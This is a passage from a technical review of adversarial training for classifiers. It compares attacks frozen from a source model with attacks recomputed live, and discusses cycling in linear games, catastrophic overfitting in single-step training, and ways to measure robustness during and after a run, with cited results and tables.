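The robust loss is $-w\cdot\mu+\varepsilon\|w\|_1+\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2$, and each weight can be chosen separately. The best strong weight is $1.0-0.3=0.7$. A positive weak weight lowers the first term by 0.1 per unit but raises the second by 0.3, and a negative one raises both terms, so the best weak weight is zero. The robust optimum is thus $(0.7,\,0)$, with a robust accuracy of 91.9%.

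Attacks frozen from the standard model lower both means by 0.3, so training on them gives the weights $(0.7,\,-0.2)$. This model scores 92.7% on the frozen attacks, which looks better than the optimum. On live attacks it scores 87.0%, worse than the standard model, which never trained on attacks. Because the weight on the weak feature has changed sign, the average margin is 0.53 on frozen attacks but 0.41 on live ones, a difference of $2\times0.3\times0.2=0.12$.

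Frozen attacks reduce robust accuracy only late in training. Suppose training starts from the standard model and takes gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The weak weight goes from 0.100 to 0.070, 0.043, 0.019 and $-0.003$. Over these four updates, frozen and live attacks are identical, and robust accuracy rises from 91.2% to 91.9%. After that, the weight in the frozen run continues towards $-0.2$ and robust accuracy falls to 87.0%, while accuracy on the frozen attacks keeps rising. The robust accuracy curve resembles robust overfitting, but the cause must be different, because the example uses the true distribution and has no finite training set to overfit. Robust overfitting also differs in that accuracy on live attacks against the training data keeps improving.

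### Retraining to the optimum each round

Recomputing the attack on each new model and retraining does not fix the problem, because the solutions alternate forever between $(0.7,\,-0.2)$ and $(0.7,\,0.4)$. At $(0.7,\,-0.2)$, the worst attack still lowers the strong feature's mean by 0.3, but it now raises the weak feature's mean from 0.1 to 0.4, so retraining gives $(0.7,\,0.4)$. The next attack lowers the weak mean from 0.1 to $-0.2$, and retraining gives $(0.7,\,-0.2)$ again.

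| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the attacks used in training | Accuracy on live attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0.1)$, standard training | 97.8% | none used | 91.2% |
| $(0.7,\,-0.2)$, odd rounds | 96.9% | 92.7% | 87.0% |
| $(0.7,\,0.4)$, even rounds | 96.7% | 94.7% | 84.5% |
| $(0.7,\,0)$, robust optimum | 97.7% | none used | 91.9% |

The cycle occurs even if training starts at the optimum, where the weak weight is exactly zero. All perturbations of the weak feature then give the same loss, and the formula, with $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, leaves that feature unchanged, so retraining gives it a weight of 0.1. Of these perturbations, only a shift of $-0.1y$ would keep the learner at the optimum, because it cancels the weak feature's mean and leaves nothing to learn from that feature.

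*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this. It treats adversarial training as a game in which an attacker and a learner take turns giving their best response to the other's last move. The learner is a linear classifier with the hinge loss (which is zero once the margin reaches 1) and a penalty on large weights. The features can have any distributions with means $y\mu_i$, as long as they are independent given the label. A feature counts as non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, as the weak feature does here. If the weight on such a feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa.

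That alone would allow the weights to shrink to zero. To rule this out, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one reliable feature and many weak ones, and an attack budget more than twice the mean of each weak feature. An attack of that size reverses a weak feature's sign and makes it more predictive than before, just as 0.1 becomes $-0.2$ above. With enough weak features and a strong enough weight penalty, the learner keeps relying on the weak features and the weights never converge.

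The game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player can improve on alone. They prove that the equilibrium classifier is unique and gives non-robust features no weight. The equilibrium attack shifts the mean of those features to zero, as the $-0.1y$ shift does in the example. So alternating training fails here even though a good solution exists and each player solves its own problem perfectly.

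The synthetic test had 2,000 weak features with means and standard deviations of 0.01, an attack budget of 0.02, and one reliable feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the robust loss directly, by putting the formula for the worst attack into the objective, gave 70% for both clean and robust accuracy, as expected from a model that uses only the reliable feature.

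### Small steps on live attacks

Ordinary adversarial training does not retrain to the optimum before each new attack. It takes one step. In the two-feature example, a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weak weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its current target, which is $-0.2$ when the weight is positive and $0.4$ when it is negative:

$$w_2\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta)\,w_2+\eta\,\big(0.1-0.3\,\mathrm{sign}(w_2)\big)$$

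Full retraining is the case $\eta=1$. For smaller $\eta$, once the weight has crossed zero, it stays between $-0.2\eta$ and $0.4\eta$, so the oscillation shrinks with the learning rate, as it did in the one-weight model. In the run above, the weak weight under live attacks goes from $-0.003$ to 0.037, then 0.013, $-0.008$ and 0.033, staying close to the correct value.

With small steps, the live attacks also average out to the equilibrium attack. A positive weight falls by about $0.2\eta$ per update and a negative one rises by about $0.4\eta$, so the weight is positive roughly two-thirds of the time. The attack on the weak feature, measured in the direction of the label, therefore averages $\tfrac23(-0.3)+\tfrac13(0.3)=-0.1$, which cancels the feature even though no single live attack does.

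Between one step and full retraining lies a range of refresh intervals. If the learner takes $k$ steps on each attack, the result is the same as one step of size $1-(1-\eta)^k$. With $\eta=0.1$ and the strong weight settled at 0.7, the weak weight then stays within these limits:

| Updates per attack | Range of the weak weight | Lowest robust accuracy in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $-0.02$ to $0.04$ | 91.5% |
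| 5 | $-0.08$ to $0.16$ | 89.8% |
| 20 | $-0.18$ to $0.35$ | 85.8% |
| No limit | $-0.2$ to $0.4$ | 84.5% |

Balcan and colleagues saw the same pattern on real images. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 on MNIST, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, alternating training had a robust accuracy of about 20%, compared with about 80% for direct minimisation of the robust loss. But with only one gradient step per attack, the two methods did about equally well. A second step cut the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10%, and a third by almost 20%.

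They call the one-step result surprising, but Danskin's theorem explains it. With an exact attack and one step per attack, the two methods make the same update. I therefore read their non-convergence theorem as a result about stale attacks and full retraining, not as a prediction that ordinary adversarial training will cycle.

Keeping old attacks is another way to make training converge. Suppose each round adds the newest attacked data to a pool and the learner retrains on the whole pool. In the example, the weak weight goes $-0.2$, 0.1, 0, 0.025, $-0.02$, 0.05, and after $t$ rounds it lies between $-0.2/t$ and $0.4/t$. Each new attack has less influence than the last, so pooling works like a decreasing learning rate.

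How well pooling works depends on which solution the learner picks. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study linear classifiers under $\ell_2$ attacks when some classifier separates the classes perfectly. Their learner also keeps every past attack, but it may return any classifier that makes no errors on the pool. In the worst case, it keeps returning fragile classifiers for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension, even when the original data has only two points.

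Gradient steps on live attacks avoid this. The simplest case they analyse is a version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates only on examples it gets wrong, here after the attack. If inputs have length at most 1, the best classifier keeps every example at a distance of at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, and the budget $\alpha$ is smaller than $\gamma$, the algorithm makes at most

$$\Big(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\Big)^2$$

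updates before every example is at least $\alpha$ from the boundary. With $\gamma=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.4$ that is 12 updates, in any number of dimensions. For logistic regression, Charles and colleagues obtain a polynomial bound in place of this simple one.

### The same example under an $\ell_2$ budget

The cycle also depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the worst attack on a linear classifier is $-y\varepsilon\,w/\|w\|_2$, which rotates smoothly with the weights, so a frozen attack weakens gradually. If the new weights are at an angle $\theta$ to the source weights, the frozen attack removes $\cos\theta$ times as much margin as the live one. At 10 degrees it removes 1.5% less, and the penalty becomes a reward only beyond 90 degrees.

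Full retraining can converge in this case. With the same means, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.3 and a start at $(0.7,\,0.4)$, the weak weight takes the values 0.4, $-0.049$, 0.120, 0.049, 0.079 and settles at 0.070, its value at the $\ell_2$ robust optimum. With a budget above about 0.5, it would not settle, because each retraining would overshoot by more than the last. The robust optimum also differs from the $\ell_\infty$ one, because the $\ell_2$ attack shrinks both weights by the same proportion instead of removing the weak feature.

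### Exact dynamics in high dimensions

In *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) works out whole training curves for $\ell_2$ attacks. The models depend on the input only through one weighted sum $w\cdot x$, as linear and logistic regression do. The inputs come from a Gaussian or a mixture of two Gaussians, and the models are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on one example at a time, with each example used once. The attack is the exact solution of the inner maximisation, which is easy to find because an attack can only move $w\cdot x$ up or down by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. As the dimension grows, chance differences between runs fade, and the robust loss follows the solution of a set of ordinary differential equations.

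The results are clearest for least squares, where the model predicts a number and the loss is half the squared error. If the prediction is off by $r$, the worst attack increases the error to $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Let $R$ be the average loss without an attack, so that $\sqrt{2R}$ is the root-mean-square error. For Gaussian inputs centred at zero, the average robust loss is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(w)=R(w)+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{2R(w)}+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

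Differentiating this gives a multiple of the ordinary gradient $\nabla R$ plus a multiple of $w$. Those are the two parts of an update in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ on the weights. So adversarial training behaves like ridge regression whose learning rate and penalty change during the run:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\Big(1+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,q\Big),\qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,q},\qquad q=\frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{2R(w)}}$$

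The attack's effect on the average update depends on a single ratio, $q$, the size of the weights relative to the model's error. With $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $q=1$, the effective learning rate is 1.24 times the nominal one and the penalty is 0.27. If the fit improves until $q=10$, the effective learning rate rises to 3.4 times the nominal one and the penalty falls to 0.03. A training log would record only the nominal rate, which stays constant.

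The average update matches that of ridge regression exactly, but the random variation around it does not match exactly. Sabelli bounds the resulting gap between the two learning curves over a fixed period by a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, and the constant does not grow with the dimension. In simulations the curves nearly coincide.

If $q$ converges, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the final value of the penalty. This solution keeps almost all of the weight in directions where the inputs vary a lot and removes most of it where they vary little. The theorem assumes that $q$ converges, and the simulations suggest that it does.

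When inputs have variance 1 in every direction, targets are noiseless and the learning rate is vanishing, the final penalty is zero for budgets up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, and adversarial training finds the same weights as ordinary training. Larger budgets shrink the weights, and a budget of exactly 1 halves them. At $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ and above, the weights go to zero.

In ordinary least squares without noise, any constant learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the weights steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli shows that no constant rate guarantees this under attack, because the largest rate that still moves the weights closer falls to zero at the robust optimum. Ordinary training without noise ends with every example fitted exactly, so the updates shrink to zero. Under attack, each example keeps an error of at least $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so single-example updates stay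 large and a fixed step size eventually overshoots. The run need not diverge, and a suitable decreasing rate still works.

Choosing that rate greedily can make training slow. Sabelli compares the rate that most reduces the robust loss at the next step with the rate that brings the weights closest to the optimum. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, the greedy rate can be far smaller, though a large budget reduces the difference. Both rules require knowing the data distribution, and the second also requires knowing the optimum, so they are useful as benchmarks but not as practical schedules.

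### What changes in a deep network

These calculations use a fixed set of features, whereas a deep network learns its own. Its worst perturbation also varies from one image to the next, so an attack can become outdated without a change as obvious as a weight switching sign. The inner maximisation also has many local maxima, so a single ratio like $q$ is unlikely to describe how the attack changes with the model.

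The cycling does not necessarily return when the model is non-linear. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies a non-linear network on artificial data with both robust and non-robust features. Standard training provably converges to a solution that relies on the non-robust features, while adversarial training converges to one that uses the robust features. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* describes Balcan and colleagues' result on the linear game as similar in spirit to its own account of robust overfitting, but argues that such theories cover only toy models and static players.

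The most serious omission for robust overfitting is probably data reuse. Sabelli's learner trains on each example only once, so it has no fixed training set to memorise, and neither does the two-feature example. Real training runs go through the same images a hundred times or more.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, analyse a two-layer network that reuses a finite dataset and trains on live attacks, with labels from a robust teacher model. Some examples carry a robust feature that the network cannot represent. If the teacher labels these confidently, the network can fit them only by memorising their noise, and Lee and Chung prove that this noise eventually overpowers the robust signal. They also found such examples in practice. Sixty ResNet-18 networks, trained with six variants of adversarial training, all failed on the same 5,217 training images at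 their most robust checkpoints. A much larger network had 1,559 such images, so which images are unlearnable depends on the model as well as the data.

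## Measuring the attack and the model separately during a run

Researchers can save copies of the model during an ordinary training run and later test the attacks made against any one copy on any other, even though there is no formula for the worst attack on a deep network.

### The checkpoint table

The procedure has four steps.

1. Save the model's parameters at regular intervals during training. These copies are the checkpoints.
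2. Choose a fixed set of test images and, if the attack starts at random, fixed starting points.
3. Attack the images through each checkpoint and store the results.
4. Classify every stored set with every checkpoint, and enter the accuracies in a table with the attacked checkpoint in rows and the source checkpoint in columns.

Twenty checkpoints require 20 rounds of attack and 400 rounds of classification, but a round of classification takes much less compute. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) did a partial version of this. It saved the model after each epoch, tested attacks from the saved models on the model being trained, and found that attacks from one epoch keep some of their strength in later epochs.

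The numbers below are invented. They describe an FGSM run that suffers catastrophic overfitting between epochs 20 and 30.

| Attacked checkpoint | No attack | FGSM from epoch 10 | FGSM from epoch 20 | FGSM from epoch 30 | PGD-10 through the same checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Epoch 20 | 77% | 57% | 50% | 75% | 45% |
| Epoch 30 | 85% | 60% | 57% | 88% | 0% |

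The diagonal of the FGSM columns (44%, 50%, 88%) gives each checkpoint's accuracy on its own attacks, which is what a training log records. Differences along a row come from the attacks, because the model is the same throughout. A model usually does worst on its own attacks, as at epochs 10 and 20, so the epoch-30 model doing best on its own is a warning sign. Each column holds the attacks fixed, so differences within it come from the models. In the first FGSM column, later models do steadily better on the epoch-10 attacks. In the third, the epoch-30 attacks barely affect the earlier models.

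The table also shows the separate effects of the new model and the new attacks, which a training log cannot show. From epoch 20 to epoch 30, accuracy rises by 38 points. Moving down the column first gives 7 points for the new model on the old attacks (50% to 57%), then 31 for the new attacks (57% to 88%). Moving along the row first gives 25 points for the new attacks, then 13 for the new model. The two orders give different splits because the new model does especially well on its own attacks, so neither split is the correct one.

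Every accuracy in a row is an upper limit on that model's true robust accuracy, because the worst possible attack would reduce accuracy at least as much. The limit may be very loose. For epoch 30, the lowest accuracy under FGSM is 57%, but accuracy under PGD-10 is 0%.

Batch normalisation can spoil the measurements because it behaves differently in training and in testing. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, therefore replaced it with another kind of normalisation before studying how the decision boundary moves. Measuring during the run can also affect the results. Chao Pan, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that extra tests between updates changed the random numbers used in training, and so changed which runs collapsed. It is safer to fill in the table after training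 has finished.

### The strength gap

FGSM columns alone cannot reveal a weakness that only a stronger attack finds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, measured such weaknesses with the strength gap, which is the loss under a stronger attack $B$ minus the loss under the training attack $A$, both on the same model:

$$\mathcal{G}_{A\to B}(\theta)=L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_B(\theta),\,y\big)-L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_A(\theta),\,y\big)$$

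If $B$ solved the inner maximisation exactly, the first term would be the robust loss $\phi(\theta)$. Writing $\mathcal{G}^*$ for the gap in that case, the training loss is

$$L\big(\theta,\,x+\delta_A(\theta),\,y\big)=\phi(\theta)-\mathcal{G}^*(\theta)$$

The training loss can fall simply because the gap between it and the loss under a strong attack grows. For example, if the training loss drops from 1.3 to 0.5 while the loss under a strong attack climbs from 1.4 to 6, the gap grows from 0.1 to 5.5. The model has become much less robust, even though the logged training loss has improved.

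In practice $B$ is usually PGD with 10 or 20 steps, so the measured gap is only a lower bound on $\mathcal{G}^*$. A poorly chosen $B$ can miss the problem entirely. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a check that needs no second attack. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, taken at the attacked point, they compute

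$$c=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g$$

The quantity $c$ measures how much more loss the best permitted move from the attack's final point would add if the loss were linear around that point. Training with different PGD step sizes produced models that differed in robustness, although the distributions of attack loss looked almost identical. Values of $c$ closer to zero were associated with better robustness. In the PGD runs, $c$ was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack solved its maximisation problem less well later in training.

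However, $c$ can be small even when the attack has failed. It is at most $2\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so it is close to zero wherever the gradient nearly vanishes. This can happen under gradient masking, where the gradient gives an attack little guidance.

### A collapse between two epochs

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with PGD-20. With FGSM training, accuracy fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to 0% at epoch 21. With PGD-10 training, it fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200. Li and colleagues thought both drops, which researchers usually call overfitting, looked more like underfitting, because the drop was smaller with the stronger training attack.

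In the FGSM run, the strength gap to PGD-10 was small at first, jumped at epoch 21 and stayed large. Li and colleagues also tested the FGSM perturbations from each epoch on a separate model they had trained with PGD-10, which adds a row to the checkpoint table for a model from outside the run. Perturbations from the early epochs did more and more damage to that model, but at epoch 21 their effect fell to the level of random noise.

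Li and colleagues called their explanation perturbation underfitting. Every update lowers the training loss without strengthening the attack. Making FGSM ineffective is one way to lower the loss, so training tends to widen the gap. Once FGSM's perturbations become useless, nothing in the procedure makes them effective again.

They tested this by training the attack as well. Their variant, FGSM+, still takes one step, but it stores a starting perturbation for each training image. Each update adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, and adjusts the starting perturbations and step size to raise it. With FGSM+, most of the drop in robustness disappeared, and the gap grew much less.

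A fuller version, APART, adds a learnable perturbation inside the network for each block. It reached 49.30% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.43% for PGD-10 training, and took 29 seconds per epoch instead of 133. Accuracy fell to 46.35% without the perturbations inside the network and to 48.40% without the learned starting points.

For FGSM, these results are good evidence that a failing attack causes the collapse, but they do not show which property of the learnable attack, FGSM+, prevents it. FGSM+ is stronger, carries over information from earlier epochs, and varies the size and direction of its perturbations. A useful control would vary the starts and step sizes by the same amounts at random instead of learning them.

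There is less evidence that PGD-10 weakens during training. Li and colleagues showed that the strength gap kept growing during training for PGD-5, but they did not plot it for PGD-10. Wang, Ma and colleagues found poorer convergence late in training, which is consistent with a weakening attack. But in robust overfitting, PGD-10 becomes more successful on test images, so it clearly still works there. Measuring the strength gap on both training and test images would show whether the attack weakens only on the training images.

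### Noise, or a signal for the source model

Testing attacks on a separate model can mislead, because attacks can become less effective on other models for reasons unrelated to how well they work on their source. *Going Further* (2023) attacked ten models with perturbations from a conventionally trained ResNet-50. Late in the ResNet-50's training, its accuracy on ordinary images rose while its attacks fooled the other models less often. An attack that becomes less effective on a separate model may therefore have specialised to its source without becoming weaker there.

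In the FGSM run, the strength gap shows that the attack became weak on its source model, since PGD-10 suddenly reached much higher losses on the same model. Weak perturbations can still carry label information, though. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) computed FGSM perturbations using both right and wrong labels. When the step size was close to the full budget, either kind could steer the network towards the label used to make the perturbation. Random noise contains no label information, so it could not do this. The paper calls the effect self-fitting, because the network learns to recognise label information that its own gradients put into the image.

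Earlier papers had reported signs that an attack can help the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) attributed artificially high accuracy on FGSM images to "label leaking". *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) found that, after a collapse, adding FGSM perturbations to the images that the model misclassified made it classify most of them correctly.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the perturbations to backdoor triggers, patterns that make a model predict a chosen class. With a budget of 16/255, one of their collapsed CIFAR-100 models correctly classified 39.4% of clean images, 47.4% of FGSM images and none under PGD-10. They suggest that the perturbations for each class share a weak common pattern. When they penalised perturbations for resembling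 their class average, a CIFAR-10 model ended with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 0% without the penalty.

Other measurements from the same study fit less well. After the collapse, the perturbations of different classes overlapped completely, though a strong class pattern would have kept them apart. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

*Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) added a small pattern to each image that identified its class. FGSM training consistently collapsed when the pattern's size was close to the attack budget, but the pattern did not cause a collapse when it was much smaller or much larger. This shows that such features can cause the collapse, but does not prove that they cause it on ordinary data.

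Given these studies, specialisation better describes what Li and colleagues saw at epoch 21. The perturbations affected the reference model no more than noise did, but they probably still revealed the label to the source model.

### How the collapse unfolds

*Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting". *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that it also happens with a single-step attack other than FGSM, and that when accuracy under PGD-10 collapses, accuracy under FGSM jumps on both training and test images.

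In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model, trained with FGSM steps of 8/255, against FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was unexpectedly high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The model's wrong predictions therefore lie between the clean image and the point where the training attack lands. A full-sized step misses that region, but PGD can reach it with smaller steps. They attribute this to the fixed step size, which lets the model lower its loss only where the attack lands. This is another possible explanation for why the variable steps in FGSM+ helped.

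Some training examples show the problem before the model collapses. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls them abnormal adversarial examples, because the attack lowers their loss instead of raising it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them can prevent the collapse. Wei and colleagues report that a collapsed model has lost almost all the features that several classes share.

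Teymourian and colleagues' PertAlign measure warns when a single-step attack is becoming unreliable by comparing two input gradients, one at the attack's starting point and one at the attacked image. If the loss is close to linear, the gradients point in almost the same direction and one step is enough. If their cosine similarity falls towards zero, the gradient has changed direction between the two points and a single step is no longer reliable. PertAlign adds almost no computation because training already computes nearly everything it uses. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

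Pan followed the same kind of collapse through closely spaced checkpoints. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. With even closer checkpoints, the fall in robustness took only 75 batches. Images failed at different times, and those the model had classified with the smallest lead over the next class tended to fail first. A table with one checkpoint per epoch would show a single sudden drop.

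Pan agrees with Li and colleagues that nothing in FGSM training restores a failed attack, but disagrees about what makes it fail. Li and colleagues argue that training favours the failure because a failed attack lowers the training loss. Pan argues that the weights drift towards the failure by chance, because the training loss hardly changes along the way. To test this, Pan started from a running average of the weights, which stayed robust during the collapse, and moved in a straight line to the current weights, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared.

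This striking result does not rule out a reward for the collapse. Pan's training uses label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns some of the target probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes and the usual form of smoothing, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, and a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of a loss of 1.8 is about a sixth of the gap between those values. The jump in FGSM accuracy in other runs also suggests that the collapse can improve performance on the training attack.

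Pan's own remedy gives another reason to doubt that the drift happens purely by chance. The remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. It worked with a modified training method, with no collapse in four CIFAR-10 runs, but failed with plain FGSM. Pan attributes the failure to a persistent direction in the drift under plain FGSM, which eventually carries the average along with it.

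The norm may also matter. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that single-step training collapsed under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 but stayed stable under an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to input gradients concentrated in a few coordinates, because FGSM still moves all the other coordinates by the full budget.

These two budgets are far from equal, though. On a CIFAR-10 image, the $\ell_\infty$ attack can make a change with a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx1.74$, about 14 times the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.125. Mehouachi and Jabari also tried norms in between and found that those closer to $\ell_2$ prevented the collapse but somewhat reduced robustness. But at the same nominal budget, those norms also limit the attack to shorter perturbations, so its shape and size changed together.

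### The speed of the decision boundary

Accuracies in a table are averages over many images, and a small average gain can conceal losses on some of them. Xu and colleagues measured each image separately. For a correctly classified image $x$, let $R$ be its distance to the nearest point $\hat{x}$ on the decision boundary. Let $M$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that $M=0$ at $\hat{x}$. If training changes the parameters at rate $\theta'$, then under the $\ell_\infty$ norm the distance changes at the speed

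$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{\nabla_\theta M(\hat{x},\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x M(\hat{x},\theta)\|_1}$$

The numerator is how fast the update raises the correct class's lead at the old boundary point, and the denominator converts this into a distance. If an update raises the lead by 0.02 and the lead changes by 10 per unit of distance, the boundary moves 0.002 away from the image, about half a colour level on the scale from 0 to 255. A negative speed means the boundary is moving closer and the image is becoming easier to attack.

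Xu and colleagues applied one update of PGD-10 training to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 models. The first had only ordinary training, with 85% clean accuracy and no robustness. The second had adversarial training, with 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under PGD-20. Among the images in the update batch that were correctly classified and within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% had a negative speed in the first model and 29.4% in the second.

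The conflict here is between images, unlike in Section 2's example of tied attacks, where it was between perturbations of one image. This conflict need not be permanent, because later updates may move the boundary back. The measurement covers one update on each model, and the formula describes an infinitely small step. The search for $\hat{x}$ may also find a boundary point that is only locally the nearest.

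Xu and colleagues then designed a training method, DyART, that prioritizes images close to the boundary. On the conventionally trained model, it cut the share of negative speeds among images within 4/255 of the boundary from 29.2% to 15.3%. In full training runs on a larger network, it raised final robust accuracy from 53.20% to 54.69%. This gain is modest, and the better boundary movement may account for only part of it, since DyART also changes the training objective in other ways.

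### Measuring final robustness

Xu and colleagues measured those final accuracies with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. Strong attacks like these, computed on the final model, are the proper test of its robustness. Attacks computed on other checkpoints help explain how a run developed, but they can make the final model look much more robust than it is.

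The choice of attack can decide the verdict. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-10 models, attacked with a budget of 16/255, gave these results:

| Attack on the final model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.03% |
| PGD-10 | 11.40% |
| PGD-50 | 3.74% |
| AutoAttack | 0.08% |

PGD-10 is still useful during training. *Fast is better than free* saved some failing FGSM runs by measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when that accuracy fell. But a model can pass such a check without being robust. Pan reports a run in which accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high on the held-out images used for monitoring, even though the model had lost its robustness on the test set.

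## Training on a fixed set of attacks instead

Saved checkpoints show how a model and its attacks changed together, but not what the model would have learned if the attacks had stayed the same. To find that out, researchers compute the attacks once, before training begins, and train a new model on the attacked examples. The training data don't depend on the model being trained, so this is ordinary supervised learning on an unusual dataset.

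### The procedure and its three tests

1. Train a source model, usually on clean data, and freeze its parameters.
2. Attack every training example once through the source model, and store the result with its correct label.
3. Train a new model on the stored examples, without any further attacks.
4. Test the new model on clean test inputs, on test inputs attacked through the frozen source model, and on test inputs attacked through the new model itself.

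Some researchers use static adversarial augmentation, which adds the stored attacks to the clean data instead of replacing it. In both versions, a falling training loss can only mean that the model fits the stored data better.

The three tests in step 4 distinguish outcomes that any two of them would confuse:

| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on frozen attacks | Accuracy on live attacks | Likely explanation |
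|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model is robust beyond the stored attacks |
| High | High | Low | The model copes only with perturbations like the stored ones |
| Low | High | Low | The model uses the perturbation to predict the label |
| High | Low | Low | The model never learned to handle the stored attacks |

Only the live test distinguishes the first row from the second, only the clean test distinguishes the second from the third, and only the frozen test distinguishes the second from the fourth. The frozen test should use attacks on test inputs, because a large network can memorise its training inputs whatever the perturbations look like. In the two-feature example of Section 3, the model trained on frozen attacks was a mild case of the second row.

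Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, found a clearer case with breast-cancer images. They attacked a trained classifier, added the attacked images to its training data and retrained its final layers. The new model withstood 90% of the stored attacks, and its accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. But they could still easily find new attacks that worked, though they give no figure. They conclude that adversarial training is a "never-ending defense", which is fair for the version they tested but not for training that generates new attacks as the model changes.

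### A static control on income data

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared frozen and live attacks directly. The paper is mainly about fairness between men and women and uses the frozen attacks as a control. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult Income data, a standard set of census records. The attacks may change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, within a budget measured in standard deviations of each feature.

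For the static version, they trained a standard model, froze it, and used it to make ten PGD-attacked copies of the data. They then trained a new model on the clean data and the copies together. They did this for logistic regression and for a small neural network with one hidden layer. All the attacks in the table are live, and the scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners. Random guessing would score 50%.

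| Model | Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Standard | 76.45% | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression | Frozen attacks | 69.56% | 54.98% | 40.38% | 29.58% |
| Logistic regression | Live attacks | 74.02% | 73.28% | 72.54% | 71.88% |
| Small network | Standard | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% |
| Small network | Frozen attacks | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% |
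| Small network | Live attacks | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% |

Under attack, the models trained on frozen attacks did worse than the standard models, which were trained without any attacks. For the small network, clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the frozen version scored highest of the three. The models trained on live attacks still resisted attacks at 0.3, three times the largest change the training attack could make to any feature.

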